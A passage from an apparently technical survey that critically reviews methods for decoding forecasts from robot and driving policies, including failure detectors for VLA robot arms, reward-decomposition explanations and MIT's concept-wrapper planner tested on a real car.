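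Using one network for every reward would avoid the differences between training runs that complicate comparisons of separately trained policies. But since $\alpha_{\text{col}}$ is an input, a probe could combine it with a simple cue, such as the gap to the truck, and appear to decode an expected penalty. A fair baseline would need the reward weights, the gap, the speeds and the policy's next action as inputs.

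## Forecasts read from robot policies

Failures are easier to collect with robots than with cars because a dropped cup does less damage than a crash, so several robot studies could test their forecasts on real hardware. Most of them probe VLAs, which learn mainly by imitation. Fewer studies probe robots trained with rewards, but one traced information about the ground through a walking policy almost to its output.

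### Terrain in a walking policy without cameras

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to walk up and down stairs without cameras or depth sensors. At each control step, its policy receives 50 numbers, such as joint angles, joint velocities and the previous action. None of them measures the ground, so the policy can detect a stair only from what happens when a foot hits it. A recurrent layer gathers this evidence over time. Its output passes through a layer called the shared trunk, then through two more layers that lead to the action.

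Reward was not the only influence on these activations. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructed facts about the next control step from the trunk's activations. Its error was part of the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\lVert W(y_{t+1} - \hat y_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ contains the body's velocity, a noise-free copy of the policy's inputs, and a scan of ground heights near the robot. The decoder's reconstruction is $\hat y_{t+1}$, $W$ puts the quantities on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra loss. The policy never receives the reconstruction, and engineers discard the decoder after training.

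Pan and colleagues then froze the policy and fitted ridge probes at the trunk and the two later layers, using separate simulated environments for fitting and testing. For each quantity, one probe predicted the true value and another predicted the decoder's reconstruction. These are the R² scores at the last layer before the action:

| Quantity | True value | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
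| Scan of ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Summary features of the heights | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Body's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The reconstructions are easier to decode because the decoder computes them from the trunk's activations, so the network already holds everything that determines them. The true terrain includes stairs that no foot has touched yet. Suppose the decoder always outputs the average terrain that goes with the current activations, which is the output that minimises its squared error. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in the true terrain that this output captures. The best linear probe on a later layer then satisfies

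$$R^2_{\text{true}} = \rho\, R^2_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

because nothing in the activations predicts the remaining variation. The scores for the height scan give $\rho \approx 0.54/0.92 \approx 0.59$, so about 40% of the variation in ground height would be out of reach of any probe on this policy. That is a rough figure, since the real decoder is imperfect and its target is one step later.

The 0.54 measures how much information the last layer contains about the actual ground, while the 0.92 measures how much of the trunk's estimate remains after two more layers. The 0.92 could be just as high if that estimate were wrong.

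The extra loss made terrain decodable at the trunk by design, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the results from the two later layers as stronger evidence, because those layers received no gradient from the reconstruction loss. But those layers take their input from the trunk, and even layers with random weights pass on much of what they receive. Probing a copy of the policy with random weights in the later layers would show whether training for reward helped to preserve the terrain information.

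Probing a policy trained on reward alone would be another useful comparison. Pan and colleagues trained such a policy, and it earned less reward and reached less difficult terrain than their full version, which also learned to reconstruct the terrain. Their main probe results cover only the full version, so they don't show how much terrain information a policy learns from reward alone. The full version's better walking suggests that learning to reconstruct the terrain helped, but it doesn't prove that the policy acts on the decoded slope.

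The policy also did not anticipate the first stair. In one climb that Pan and colleagues followed in detail, the reconstructed ground was still nearly flat when a foot first struck the stair, with a slope of 0.175 radians compared with a true slope of about 0.3. The estimate overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second and moved back towards the true value about a second after the impact. Once the robot is climbing, the activations could in principle help predict the next stair, because stairs are regular. But the training target was only 20 milliseconds ahead, so the probes mostly decode an estimate of the present.

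Pan and colleagues also tried a longer forecast by feeding the decoder's reconstructed observations back into the policy for 50 steps, or one second. During steady climbing, the predicted robot kept alternating its legs, but just after the first impact it ended in a badly unbalanced pose. They warn that this pose doesn't predict a real fall, because the reconstruction errors accumulate. The longer forecast was therefore less reliable after the impact, when a warning would have been useful, than during steady climbing.

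Policies trained with the same method climbed real stairs on a humanoid and on a Go1, a four-legged robot, but the probe results come only from the humanoid policy in simulation. They cover physical quantities, not reward, although the reward has 19 named terms, including a penalty for stumbling. Probing for the future stumbling penalty would be a natural next step towards the forecasts of reward components that are missing from the driving research.

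### Predicting how the scene will change

The robot arms in the remaining studies run on VLAs trained by imitation. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) describe OpenVLA as trained by reinforcement learning because they count behaviour cloning as a special case of it, but OpenVLA's training used no reward.

They tested whether its activations predict how the scene will change. Their target was the difference between two embeddings, the vectors that represent the scene at the network's input:

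$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t, \qquad K \in \{1, 3, 10, 30\}$$

The data came from 400 episodes of LIBERO's simulated tasks, totaling 66,931 steps. The study fitted linear and small non-linear probes to four layers and compared them with probes on the current embedding alone. The best activation probe had a higher R² than the best embedding probe at all four horizons and in all four task groups.

The baseline matters here because a positive R² is easy to get. Suppose one number in the embedding fluctuates around a constant average, and its values $K$ steps apart have correlation $\rho_K$. Simply predicting that it will drift back towards its average gives

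$$R^2 = \frac{1 - \rho_K}{2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.05, and with 0.4 it is 0.30. Scenes further apart in time are less alike, so the score can rise with the horizon even if the probe has learned nothing about how the robot affects the scene. Molinari and colleagues did find higher scores at longer horizons. But the embedding probes get the same benefit, so it doesn't explain why the activation probes did better.

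A more likely explanation is that the activations contain the robot's next action. OpenVLA's layers produce that action, and the moving arm accounts for much of what changes in the image. A probe could decode the movement and predict roughly where the arm will appear, but this would forecast only the policy's own motion. Adding the chosen action to the baseline would show whether the activations contain anything else about the coming scene, such as whether the gripper will miss the cup. The comparison also gave the activations more chances to score well, because their best score was selected from probes on several layers, including some that also received the embedding.

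### One failure detector for many tasks

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) predicted failure directly. They wanted a single detector that would work on tasks it had never seen, because people keep giving VLAs new instructions and nobody can collect failures for each one. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on many tasks and recorded the last-layer vectors that the network converts into actions.

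One version of the detector is a small network $g$ with two layers. It scores the feature vector $z_\tau$ at each step and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \sigma(g(z_\tau))$$

The other version is a small recurrent network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both versions learn from successful and failed rollouts, with one label per rollout, so every step of a failed rollout counts as failing, including the opening steps, when nothing has gone wrong yet. This rewards the detector for finding early signs of trouble, but also for recognising difficult starting positions.

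Elapsed time could have confounded the LIBERO tests, because LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failures run to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. The first version's score is especially vulnerable to this problem because it can only rise during a rollout. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one.

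In simulation, the first version had an average ROC-AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. On a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, it scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. The real-robot test used 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, so knowing which tasks are hard could not raise the score the way it can in an unbalanced dataset.

The drop on the real arm may be due to the greater variety of tasks and failures there. In a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's features on LIBERO, failures from different tasks fell in the same region, which Gu and colleagues call a "failure zone". But in most of these failures the arm moved erratically into odd positions outside the camera's view, so the features could have fallen in the same region simply because the images looked alike. The same kind of plot for the real arm showed no clear separation.

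Gu and colleagues also asked people to mark when each failed attempt went wrong, and compared those times with the detector's alarms. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of failures right after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector must have relied on the instruction, the layout of the objects or the policy's initial response to them. It may have learned which starts tend to end badly, which is useful but different from detecting that an attempt is going wrong. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses successful rollouts to limit false alarms, but false alarms still exceeded the intended rate on new tasks in this setting.

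The scores are also not probabilities, since the running sum can exceed 1. *VLAConf* (2026) proposes first measuring how well successful demonstrations support the current state, then using actual outcomes to convert that measure into a probability of success.

### Warnings in the last few steps

A label for the whole rollout doesn't show when the failure became predictable. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) labelled individual steps instead. A simulated arm attempted each of five LIBERO tasks 20 times. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%.

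Logistic probes were fitted to activations at three layers. In the test, a step counted as positive if a failure occurred at that step or within the next 15. At layer 16, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.972 on steps from failed attempts, but a PR-AUC of only 0.352.

These two numbers are compatible because very few steps fall inside the window. One of the weaker monitors in the study had a ROC-AUC of 0.585 and a PR-AUC of 0.035, which suggests that about 3% of steps were positive. A PR-AUC of 0.352 is therefore about ten times what random guessing would achieve. But at that rate, a detector that caught 90% of the positive steps and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would be right in only about 36% of its flags.

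The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new attempts. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on separate runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A second run can nearly repeat the first, so the probe may have matched test episodes to ones it was fitted on. They state this limitation and call the result "retrospective separability". They also fitted the probe with a 20-step window but tested it with a 15-step window.

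The labels are also a problem because a probe could identify the steps before some failures by detecting that the robot is already stuck, without forecasting anything. A program logged a failure when the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped an object or stalled. If none of these happened, it logged the failure at the time limit. It counted the robot as stalled if it got hardly any closer to its target over 25 steps, so the 15-step window before such a failure lies entirely within the stall.

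In a more demanding test, Mahato and Ren applied the probe, without refitting, to runs in which they shifted the camera image. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.689, which is still above chance, so the probe was not just detecting the black rectangle. But it might have been detecting poor image quality or a stuck robot. A third disturbance, altered colours, caused no failures and so could not test the probe.

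The layer-16 probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on runs with unaltered images, the same runs used to set its threshold. The warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps, so most were brief. Some may have been correct, because OpenVLA also failed 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images. Even so, an operator who got three or four warnings per attempt would soon ignore them.

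### Falling behind schedule

Collecting failures is still a burden, which the progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues avoids by learning only from successful demonstrations. Their monitor compares the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining with what a typical success would have left:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's output and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If $\mu_T$ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe outputs 0.8 at that step, the robot is behind by 0.3. A large enough gap triggers an alarm.

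This formula includes elapsed time. Even if the probe always output the same number, the score would rise by $1/\mu_T$ at every step, so long attempts would reach higher scores than short ones. This is a reasonable way to detect a stuck robot, but it needs no information from the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report a monitor that uses only the clock. They did apply the same procedure to the activations of Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge progress from robot videos. Its ROC-AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in the same comparison, so elapsed time alone doesn't guarantee a high ROC-AUC.

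A probe on PaliGemma, π0.5's base model, reached 0.88 in that comparison, although PaliGemma had never controlled a robot. Most of the monitor's success therefore seems to depend on visual information that a general model already represents, and training on actions added about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small gap between π0.5 and a general image encoder when they probed frozen VLAs for eventual success.

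The monitor also did well on new simulated tasks, with a ROC-AUC of 0.900 over whole attempts, but its warnings came fairly late. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the probe had caught 19% of failures by the middle of an episode, while the recurrent version of SAFE, which was trained on 300 failed attempts, had caught 37%. Training on failures seems to have helped SAFE detect them earlier.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 attempts at six tasks by a real Franka arm. Half the attempts failed. They marked by hand when each failure occurred and counted every later moment as failed, so the score measures how well the monitor recognises a failure that has already happened, not how well it forecasts one.

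The progress probe has a reported average of 0.78 across the six tasks, higher than any other method. But the mean of its six scores is 0.72, below the 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, another monitor that reads activations and learns only from successes. The reported averages may come from pooling all the tasks, which would explain the difference. The ranking of the two monitors depends on which average is used. The probe has a clearer lead on tasks left out of its training, with 0.81 compared with 0.69.

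One task makes even that result hard to interpret. On pouring coffee beans into a bowl, the probe scored 0.26 when its training data included the task and 0.84 when the task was left out. Training on a task should normally help, so the reversal shows how unstable individual scores can be with only 20 attempts per task. The researchers suggest that spilled beans are hard to detect because they take up little of the image and can fall even when the robot moves correctly.

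### Monitors that see only actions

An engineer who can't access a policy's activations can still monitor its actions. Some monitors sample several actions from the policy in the same situation and measure how much they differ. STAC compares consecutive action chunks over the period they both cover, so it detects a policy whose planned actions keep changing. The table compares action monitors with ones that read activations, on tasks the monitors weren't trained on. The first five rows come from Gu and colleagues and the last two from Bhardwaj and colleagues.

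| Policy | Setting | Best action-only monitor (ROC-AUC) | Activation monitor (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, simulated | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO, simulated | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| π0 | LIBERO, simulated | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| π0, reproduced version | SimplerEnv, simulated | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST | Real arm | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| π0.5 | VLABench, simulated | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| π0.5 | Real arm, scored by moment | 0.59 | 0.81 |

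The activation monitor is SAFE's first version in the first five rows and the progress probe in the last two. The third column lists the best action-only monitor in each setting, which slightly favors that approach. Even allowing for this, activations have no consistent advantage in simulation. Action-only monitors did slightly better in two settings, and the difference for π0 is much smaller than the variation between random choices of tasks.

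On real robots, the activation monitors in the table clearly outperformed the others. Gu and colleagues could test only a version of STAC that needs less computation, because sampling ten actions at a time makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. SAFE adds less than a millisecond. The reduced version of STAC scored 0.38, which is below chance, so on average the failing robots changed their plans less than the successful ones. In some of these failures the robot froze, and a frozen robot's plans can look perfectly consistent.

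A robot can also move smoothly while failing at its task. In two of Gu and colleagues' simulated examples, the gripper missed the object but the arm still moved to where it should have put the object down. A monitor that looks for hesitation may miss this kind of failure, while one that reads the activations can use information from the image of the empty gripper.

A monitor on the camera image could use the same information. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two image monitors that measure how much an image differs from those in successful attempts. In simulation, both scored close to 0.88 on familiar tasks but only about 0.66 on new ones, where even successful attempts look unusual. SAFE and the progress probe, which read the policy's activations, still scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new tasks. Reading activations was not enough by itself, since FAIL-Detect, which looks for unusual activations, fell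 from 0.90 to 0.63. SAFE and the progress probe were also trained on failure or progress labels, whereas the image monitors only detect novelty. Training an image network on the same labels would be a fairer test of whether the policy's activations add anything.

Mahato and Ren's action-only monitor did no better than chance. They made small random changes to the image and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.496. But they did not train this monitor, whereas they fitted the probe to near-copies of the test episodes. The gap between 0.496 and the probe's 0.972 is therefore weak evidence of how the two sources of information compare.

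Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined the two approaches. They recorded activations from π0.5's action expert, the part that generates movements, while the model attempted simulated LIBERO tasks. Their probes predicted the direction of the robot's action and the state of its gripper, and they used the probes' confidence to predict whether the attempt would fail.

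Confidence in the action's direction was the strongest signal. Summaries of the policy's attention to the image also helped, while the gripper probes were weaker. The baselines were the distance from a typical successful attempt and probes trained on random labels, and the direction probe needed meaningful labels to work well. Each signal summarises a whole episode, so the ranking doesn't show how far in advance any of them could predict the outcome.

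Probing the action expert may give different information from probing the vision-language layers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. Across several VLAs, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that the action layers encode how the robot and objects are moving, while the vision-language layers encode the goal. Low confidence from a direction probe may therefore mean that the policy hasn't settled on a movement, even if its other layers represent the task correctly. If so, the spread of the policy's sampled actions might give much the same warning without a probe.

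## From a forecast to an explanation of an action

An operator can use a low success score to stop a robot in time, but the score doesn't explain why the arm reached left rather than right. A forecast for a state is the same number whichever action the policy then takes. For the policy that brakes for the stopped truck nine times in ten, the value of the approach is about 1.09 whether the car brakes or drives on, so the value can't explain why the car did one rather than the other.

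People who ask why the car braked usually want to know why it braked rather than kept going. Answering them requires a forecast for each action, preferably split into a separate forecast for each part of the reward.

### Braking compared with holding speed

Let $Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$ be the expected return from reward component $c$ when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The contrast between two actions on that component is

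$$\Delta_c(a,a') = Q^{\pi}_c(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_c(s,a'),$$

and the contrasts for all the components add up to the difference in total return. For the truck they are:

| Reward component | Braking | Holding speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.72 | 2.71 | −0.99 |
| Collision | 0 | −7.29 | 7.29 |
| Total | 1.72 | −4.58 | 6.30 |

Holding speed gains 0.99 of progress and loses 7.29 through the collision, so braking is better by 6.30. Removing one component at a time shows which one determines the choice. Holding speed would be better without the collision penalty, but removing the progress reward would not change the choice. This check fails when either of two penalties is large enough on its own to make braking better. Suppose the truck is standing at a red light, and running the light adds a penalty of 5. Braking is then still better after removing either penalty, so neither looks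 decisive, even though braking is better only because of the two penalties.

The answer also depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with. If someone asks why the car braked gently rather than hard, the collision component may be zero for both actions, and the difference may come entirely from comfort.

How long the alternative lasts matters just as much. In the table, the car holds its speed for three steps, but the definition of $Q^{\pi}_c$ changes only one action. If the car could still stop in time after one more step at full speed, holding for that step would earn 1 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.365, or 2.22. That is more than the 1.72 for braking immediately, and the contrast would include no collision. Driving policies often choose an action ten or twenty times a second, so the car will usually still be able to stop after one more step. Towers and colleagues found something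 similar when they compared firing with doing nothing in the Atari game Seaquest. The expected rewards differed by one spike now and an opposite spike slightly later, then matched again, presumably because an agent that doesn't fire now will fire a moment later. To answer the passenger's question, the contrast has to continue the alternative for a second or more.

### A good reason and the policy's reason

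The figure of 6.30 depends on the road, the reward and what the policy does afterwards. It would apply equally to an imitation-trained policy that had only learned to brake when the back of a truck fills the image. We need the activation edits described earlier, not just a table of returns, to find out whether a forecast of the collision influenced the policy's action.

The difference between forecasting outcomes and explaining an action is greatest when the policy makes a mistake. Suppose it fails to react to the truck in low sun. The contrast still favours braking by 6.30, which doesn't explain why the car drove on. A mistaken expectation of a clear road might explain it, but a forecast fitted to real outcomes would miss that expectation because fitting pushes the forecast towards what actually happens. Such a method can justify a policy's good actions, but it can only show that the bad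 ones were bad. It therefore matters whether a method reports the policy's own expectations or a forecast fitted to outcomes.

### Forecasts for each action

A linear probe on a frozen actor needs some changes before it can give a contrast. The obvious one is to add the action to its input, so that its forecast for component $c$ is $w_c^{\top} z + u_c^{\top} a + b_c$. But subtracting the forecasts for two actions leaves

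$$u_c^{\top}(a - a'),$$

in which the activations $z$ no longer appear. The probe would give the same contrast behind a truck as on an empty road. It needs separate weights for each action, which makes the contrast $(w_{c,a} - w_{c,a'})^{\top} z$ plus a constant, or a non-linear form that lets the action and the activations interact. It also needs labels for actions that the policy avoids, which ordinary rollouts don't supply.

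Even then, the probe gives its own forecast, made from the policy's information, and not necessarily one that the policy uses.

Other methods already produce forecasts for each action, including Temporal Reward Decomposition (Towers and colleagues). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) forecasts when events will follow an action, and *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) forecasts the return from each reward component. All three studies used reward-trained policies, but none of the policies controlled cars or robots.

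| Method | Policies tested | What the estimator receives | Forecast for each action | Does the forecast choose the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with weights for each action | None known for driving rewards | The policy's activations | Return by component | No |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | Atari players | The game image | Each of the next N rewards, then the rest | Yes |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | A simulated taxi | The state and the action | Chance of each event at each later step | No |
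| CrystalBox | Computer-network controllers | The policy's activations and the action | Return by component | No |

### Forecasts that choose the action

Temporal Reward Decomposition works on agents trained by deep Q-learning (DQN), which have no separate actor. The agent's network estimates the return of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Towers and colleagues replace each estimate with a list of expected rewards, and the agent takes the action whose list has the highest sum.

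Their introductory example is a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return is 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, but these totals don't show which rewards produced them. The discounted rewards at each time step are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up. Both routes have the same undiscounted total, and down has the higher return only because most of the coins come sooner than the chest.

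The Atari experiments started from agents that already played well. The new network was trained on a million steps with recorded play, then on four million steps of its own play, with an extra loss to keep it close to the old policy. In one training run with 25 separate rewards, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN agent.

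The rewards in these games were effectively 0 or 1, so each expected reward is also the probability of getting a reward at that step. In a Space Invaders example, the agent's forecast had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while its prediction of the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. Towers and colleagues also measured which parts of a Breakout image affected each forecast. The ball mattered most for the forecast of the next step's reward, and the remaining bricks mattered more for the forecast 40 steps ahead.

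Here the expectation is the agent's own, because the agent adds up these outputs and acts on the total. A probe could not support that claim without an intervention. But the choice depends only on the total, so the timing in the explanation could be wrong without affecting behaviour. For example, if the network put a reward at step 5 that belongs at step 10, and the discounted total stayed the same, the agent would act the same way.

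The explanation also applies to the retrained agent, not the original. Towers and colleagues found that the two agents' total estimates were close, which makes the retrained agent a reasonable stand-in but doesn't prove that both reached their estimates in the same way.

The method offers less for the many driving and robot policies that have a separate actor. Towers and colleagues give a version for estimators of state value, such as a PPO critic. This version outputs one list per state, so it can't compare actions, and the actor doesn't use it when the car is on the road. The lists also divide the reward by time rather than by component, so separating the collision penalty from progress would take a further split, which the paper leaves to future work.

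### Expected events after each action

Ruggeri and colleagues treat the policy as a black box. For an event such as running out of fuel, they estimate the chance that it happens exactly $h$ steps after the action:

$$E_h(s,a) = P(\text{event at step } h \mid s,\ \text{do } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi)$$

If each event has a fixed reward, multiplying its probability by that reward gives the event's contribution to the expected reward. For example, a 10% chance of a 100-point penalty at step 6 contributes −10 at that step.

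To learn these chances, the program first estimates the discounted number of events within each horizon. The estimate for horizon $h$ moves towards

$$o_t + \gamma\,\hat Q_{h-1}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi,$$

where $o_t$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the estimates for neighbouring horizons, and undoing the discount, leaves the chance for a single step.

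The policy supplies only the next action $a_{t+1}$. Another driver can supply the action $a_t$, so the program can learn what would follow actions that the policy never takes. This partly solves the avoided-hazard problem. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the data keep returning to every combination of state and action. To meet this condition, some driver has to keep approaching the truck at full speed, which is feasible only in simulation.

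They tested the method on a taxi in a small grid, where traffic delays a move one time in ten and the taxi can run out of fuel. Two of their examples differ by a single unit of fuel. With 10 units, the forecast is that the taxi will pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, the forecast is that it will refuel first and pick up the passenger only from about step 18. An observer couldn't have guessed this threshold from the taxi's first move.

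Comparing the forecasts for different actions also helps explain the policy's choice. In one state the policy moves south, which probably leads to a quick pickup and drop-off but carries about a 50% chance of running out of fuel on the way. Moving east means refuelling first, yet the forecast losses from running out of fuel over 30 steps are similar on both routes. South is forecast to do better because the passenger's rewards come sooner and the taxi loses less to moving and refuelling.

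In such a small world, Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true chances and compare them with the forecasts. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are trustworthy. But the worst error for running out of fuel averaged 0.17 over ten runs for actions the policy takes and 0.34 for actions it doesn't. A contrast needs both forecasts, so it is only as reliable as the worse one. Most errors were underestimates because the program starts every estimate at zero, so hazards tend to look less likely than they are.

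Cutting the forecast off at a fixed horizon can also leave out much of the return. Ruggeri and colleagues show that, if no reward is larger than 1, the omitted part can be as large as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ for a horizon of $H$ steps, which is about 74 when γ = 0.99 and $H$ = 30. The taxi's episodes end fairly soon, but 30 steps of driving at ten steps a second cover only three seconds.

This method does not depend on what happens inside the policy, so it would give the same kind of explanation for a hand-written rule or an imitation-trained network that makes no forecast. The expectation comes from the explainer rather than the policy. The method can show an engineer what the policy's choices will lead to, which is often what the engineer wants to know, but it cannot show why the policy made them.

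### CrystalBox and the policy's activations

Driving research lacks a probe for reward components, and CrystalBox comes closest to one. Patel and colleagues apply it to two controllers. One picks the quality of a video stream and is rewarded for high quality and penalized for stalling and for changes in quality. The other sets how fast a sender transmits data, and its reward combines throughput, delay and loss.

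Patel and colleagues' predictor is a small neural network that takes the policy's activations and the action in question as inputs and has an output for each reward component. It therefore amounts to a non-linear probe with an action input, although they call the method model-agnostic, which suggests that it ignores the policy's internals.

Patel and colleagues train it by replaying recorded network conditions and letting the policy respond, without changing the policy itself. Some runs follow the policy throughout. Others begin with an exploratory action and then follow the policy, so the data includes outcomes for choices the policy wouldn't make. The labels are the returns observed for each component, and the loss is the squared error.

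CrystalBox uses the activations because they make the predictor easier to train, not because of evidence that the policy forecasts its own rewards. In the main comparison, it had lower errors than two methods that sample possible futures from the recorded traces. This held for all three reward components in both systems, for actions the policy took and for alternatives. The sampling methods don't use the activations, but they also aren't trained predictors, so the comparison doesn't show what the activations contribute. The natural baseline would be the same predictor trained on the raw state.

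Patel and colleagues call the explanations "high-fidelity", meaning that the forecasts are close to the returns that followed on unseen traces. In the literature on explanations, fidelity often means closeness to the model being explained. A forecast can be accurate and still lack this second kind of fidelity, since it might give the highest total to an action that the policy rejected. It would then be evidence against the choice it is meant to explain. A simple further check would be to count how often the policy's action also has the highest forecast total.

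Still, the forecasts are useful to engineers. In one example, the controller chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the stream's recent history looked similar. LIME, a common method that lists the most influential inputs, gave nearly the same list for both actions at both moments. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling at the first moment but not at the second. An operator can act on that prediction whether or not the controller chose its actions on this basis.

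The forecasts also worked as alarms. They caught most large drops in quality and most long stalls, with few false alarms. The sampling methods caught more of the quality drops, but with more false alarms, and they missed every long stall. A forecast takes less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling.

Patel and colleagues also tried to train a controller and its predictor together. When they gave the controller's loss more weight, the controller became nearly as good as one trained alone, but the predictor got worse. When they favoured the predictor, the controller got worse and the predictor didn't improve. They suspect that the returns are too noisy to learn while the policy keeps changing. If so, it may be better to add forecasts to a driving policy after it has learned to drive, as Towers and colleagues did with their games.

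### A planner that decides through named concepts

Another approach is to make the policy compute its decision from quantities that people can read. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tried this on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

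The planner learned from 80 hours of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It generates several candidate paths, computes a vector $z_i$ for each path together with the scene, scores each path and picks the one with the highest score. This score, called a reward, rates how human-like the path is and does not forecast progress or collisions, so the planner belongs with the imitation-trained policies.

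Kenny and colleagues removed the layer that computes the score. In its place they put a classifier $C$, which turns $z_i$ into scores for named concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle", and a new final layer $R'$ that receives only those concept scores:

$$r'_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

They trained these two parts to recognise labelled types of scene and to pick the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call the result a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net.

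In this design, all the information that reaches the final layer passes through the concept scores, so the choice can change only if the scores change. The design therefore settles whether the decision uses the quantities that people read, which would otherwise take an experiment to find out.

The design doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest. On unseen scenes, the concepts had an average accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% and a precision of only 23%, so a typical concept was wrong in about three of every four cases where it was flagged. Yet driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1% on every measure.

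Part of the answer may be that the concept scores contain information their names don't describe. If every candidate path had the same scores, the final layer would rate them all equally and the planner couldn't choose. But "close to cyclist" describes the scene that all the paths share. The small differences in score between paths must therefore contain information about the paths that the name leaves out. One could test how much the driving depends on this information by rounding every concept score to yes or no before it reaches the final layer, and measuring whether the car still drives as well.

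The dashboard in the car showed concept scores only for the chosen path. To explain why the car stopped rather than drove on, one would compare those scores with the scores for a path that continues, and work out how much each difference added to the final score. The network already computes everything needed for this comparison. The comparison would not give the size of an expected collision penalty, because the planner has no such penalty.

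CW-Net has other drawbacks. Someone has to choose the concepts and label a great many scenes. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set held 130 million examples. The concepts can't explain why the planner proposed these candidate paths rather than others, since the planner generates the paths earlier. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net can report that the current scene matches scenes of stopped vehicles without explaining why.

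### The cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues ran the planner on a closed course with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes it as an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, which made it a good subject for explanations.

At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team took the cone away, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept scores. This refutes the driver's explanation and supports the view that the concept played a role in the stops, because this network uses the score to make its decision. It is still unknown why the score rose.

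The car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the concept display indicated nearby parked cars. After the driver moved the car away from them, the score fell and the car drove on. This case is weaker evidence because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The team also used a variant of the network for this test.

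The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, and anyone watching would have assumed that its planner had chosen to stop. But the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. Separate rule-based safety systems had stopped the car.

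A contrast of expected returns would have given the wrong impression here. Driving on would have led to a collision, so the contrast would have strongly favoured stopping, and every number in it could have been correct. The difference in returns was a good reason to stop, but it played no part in why the planner stopped. The low concept score alone didn't prove this, since the planner could have responded to the cyclist through another concept, or the classifier could have missed one. But because of the score, the driver had reason to be cautious and the engineers knew where to look.

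### Helpful explanations and true ones

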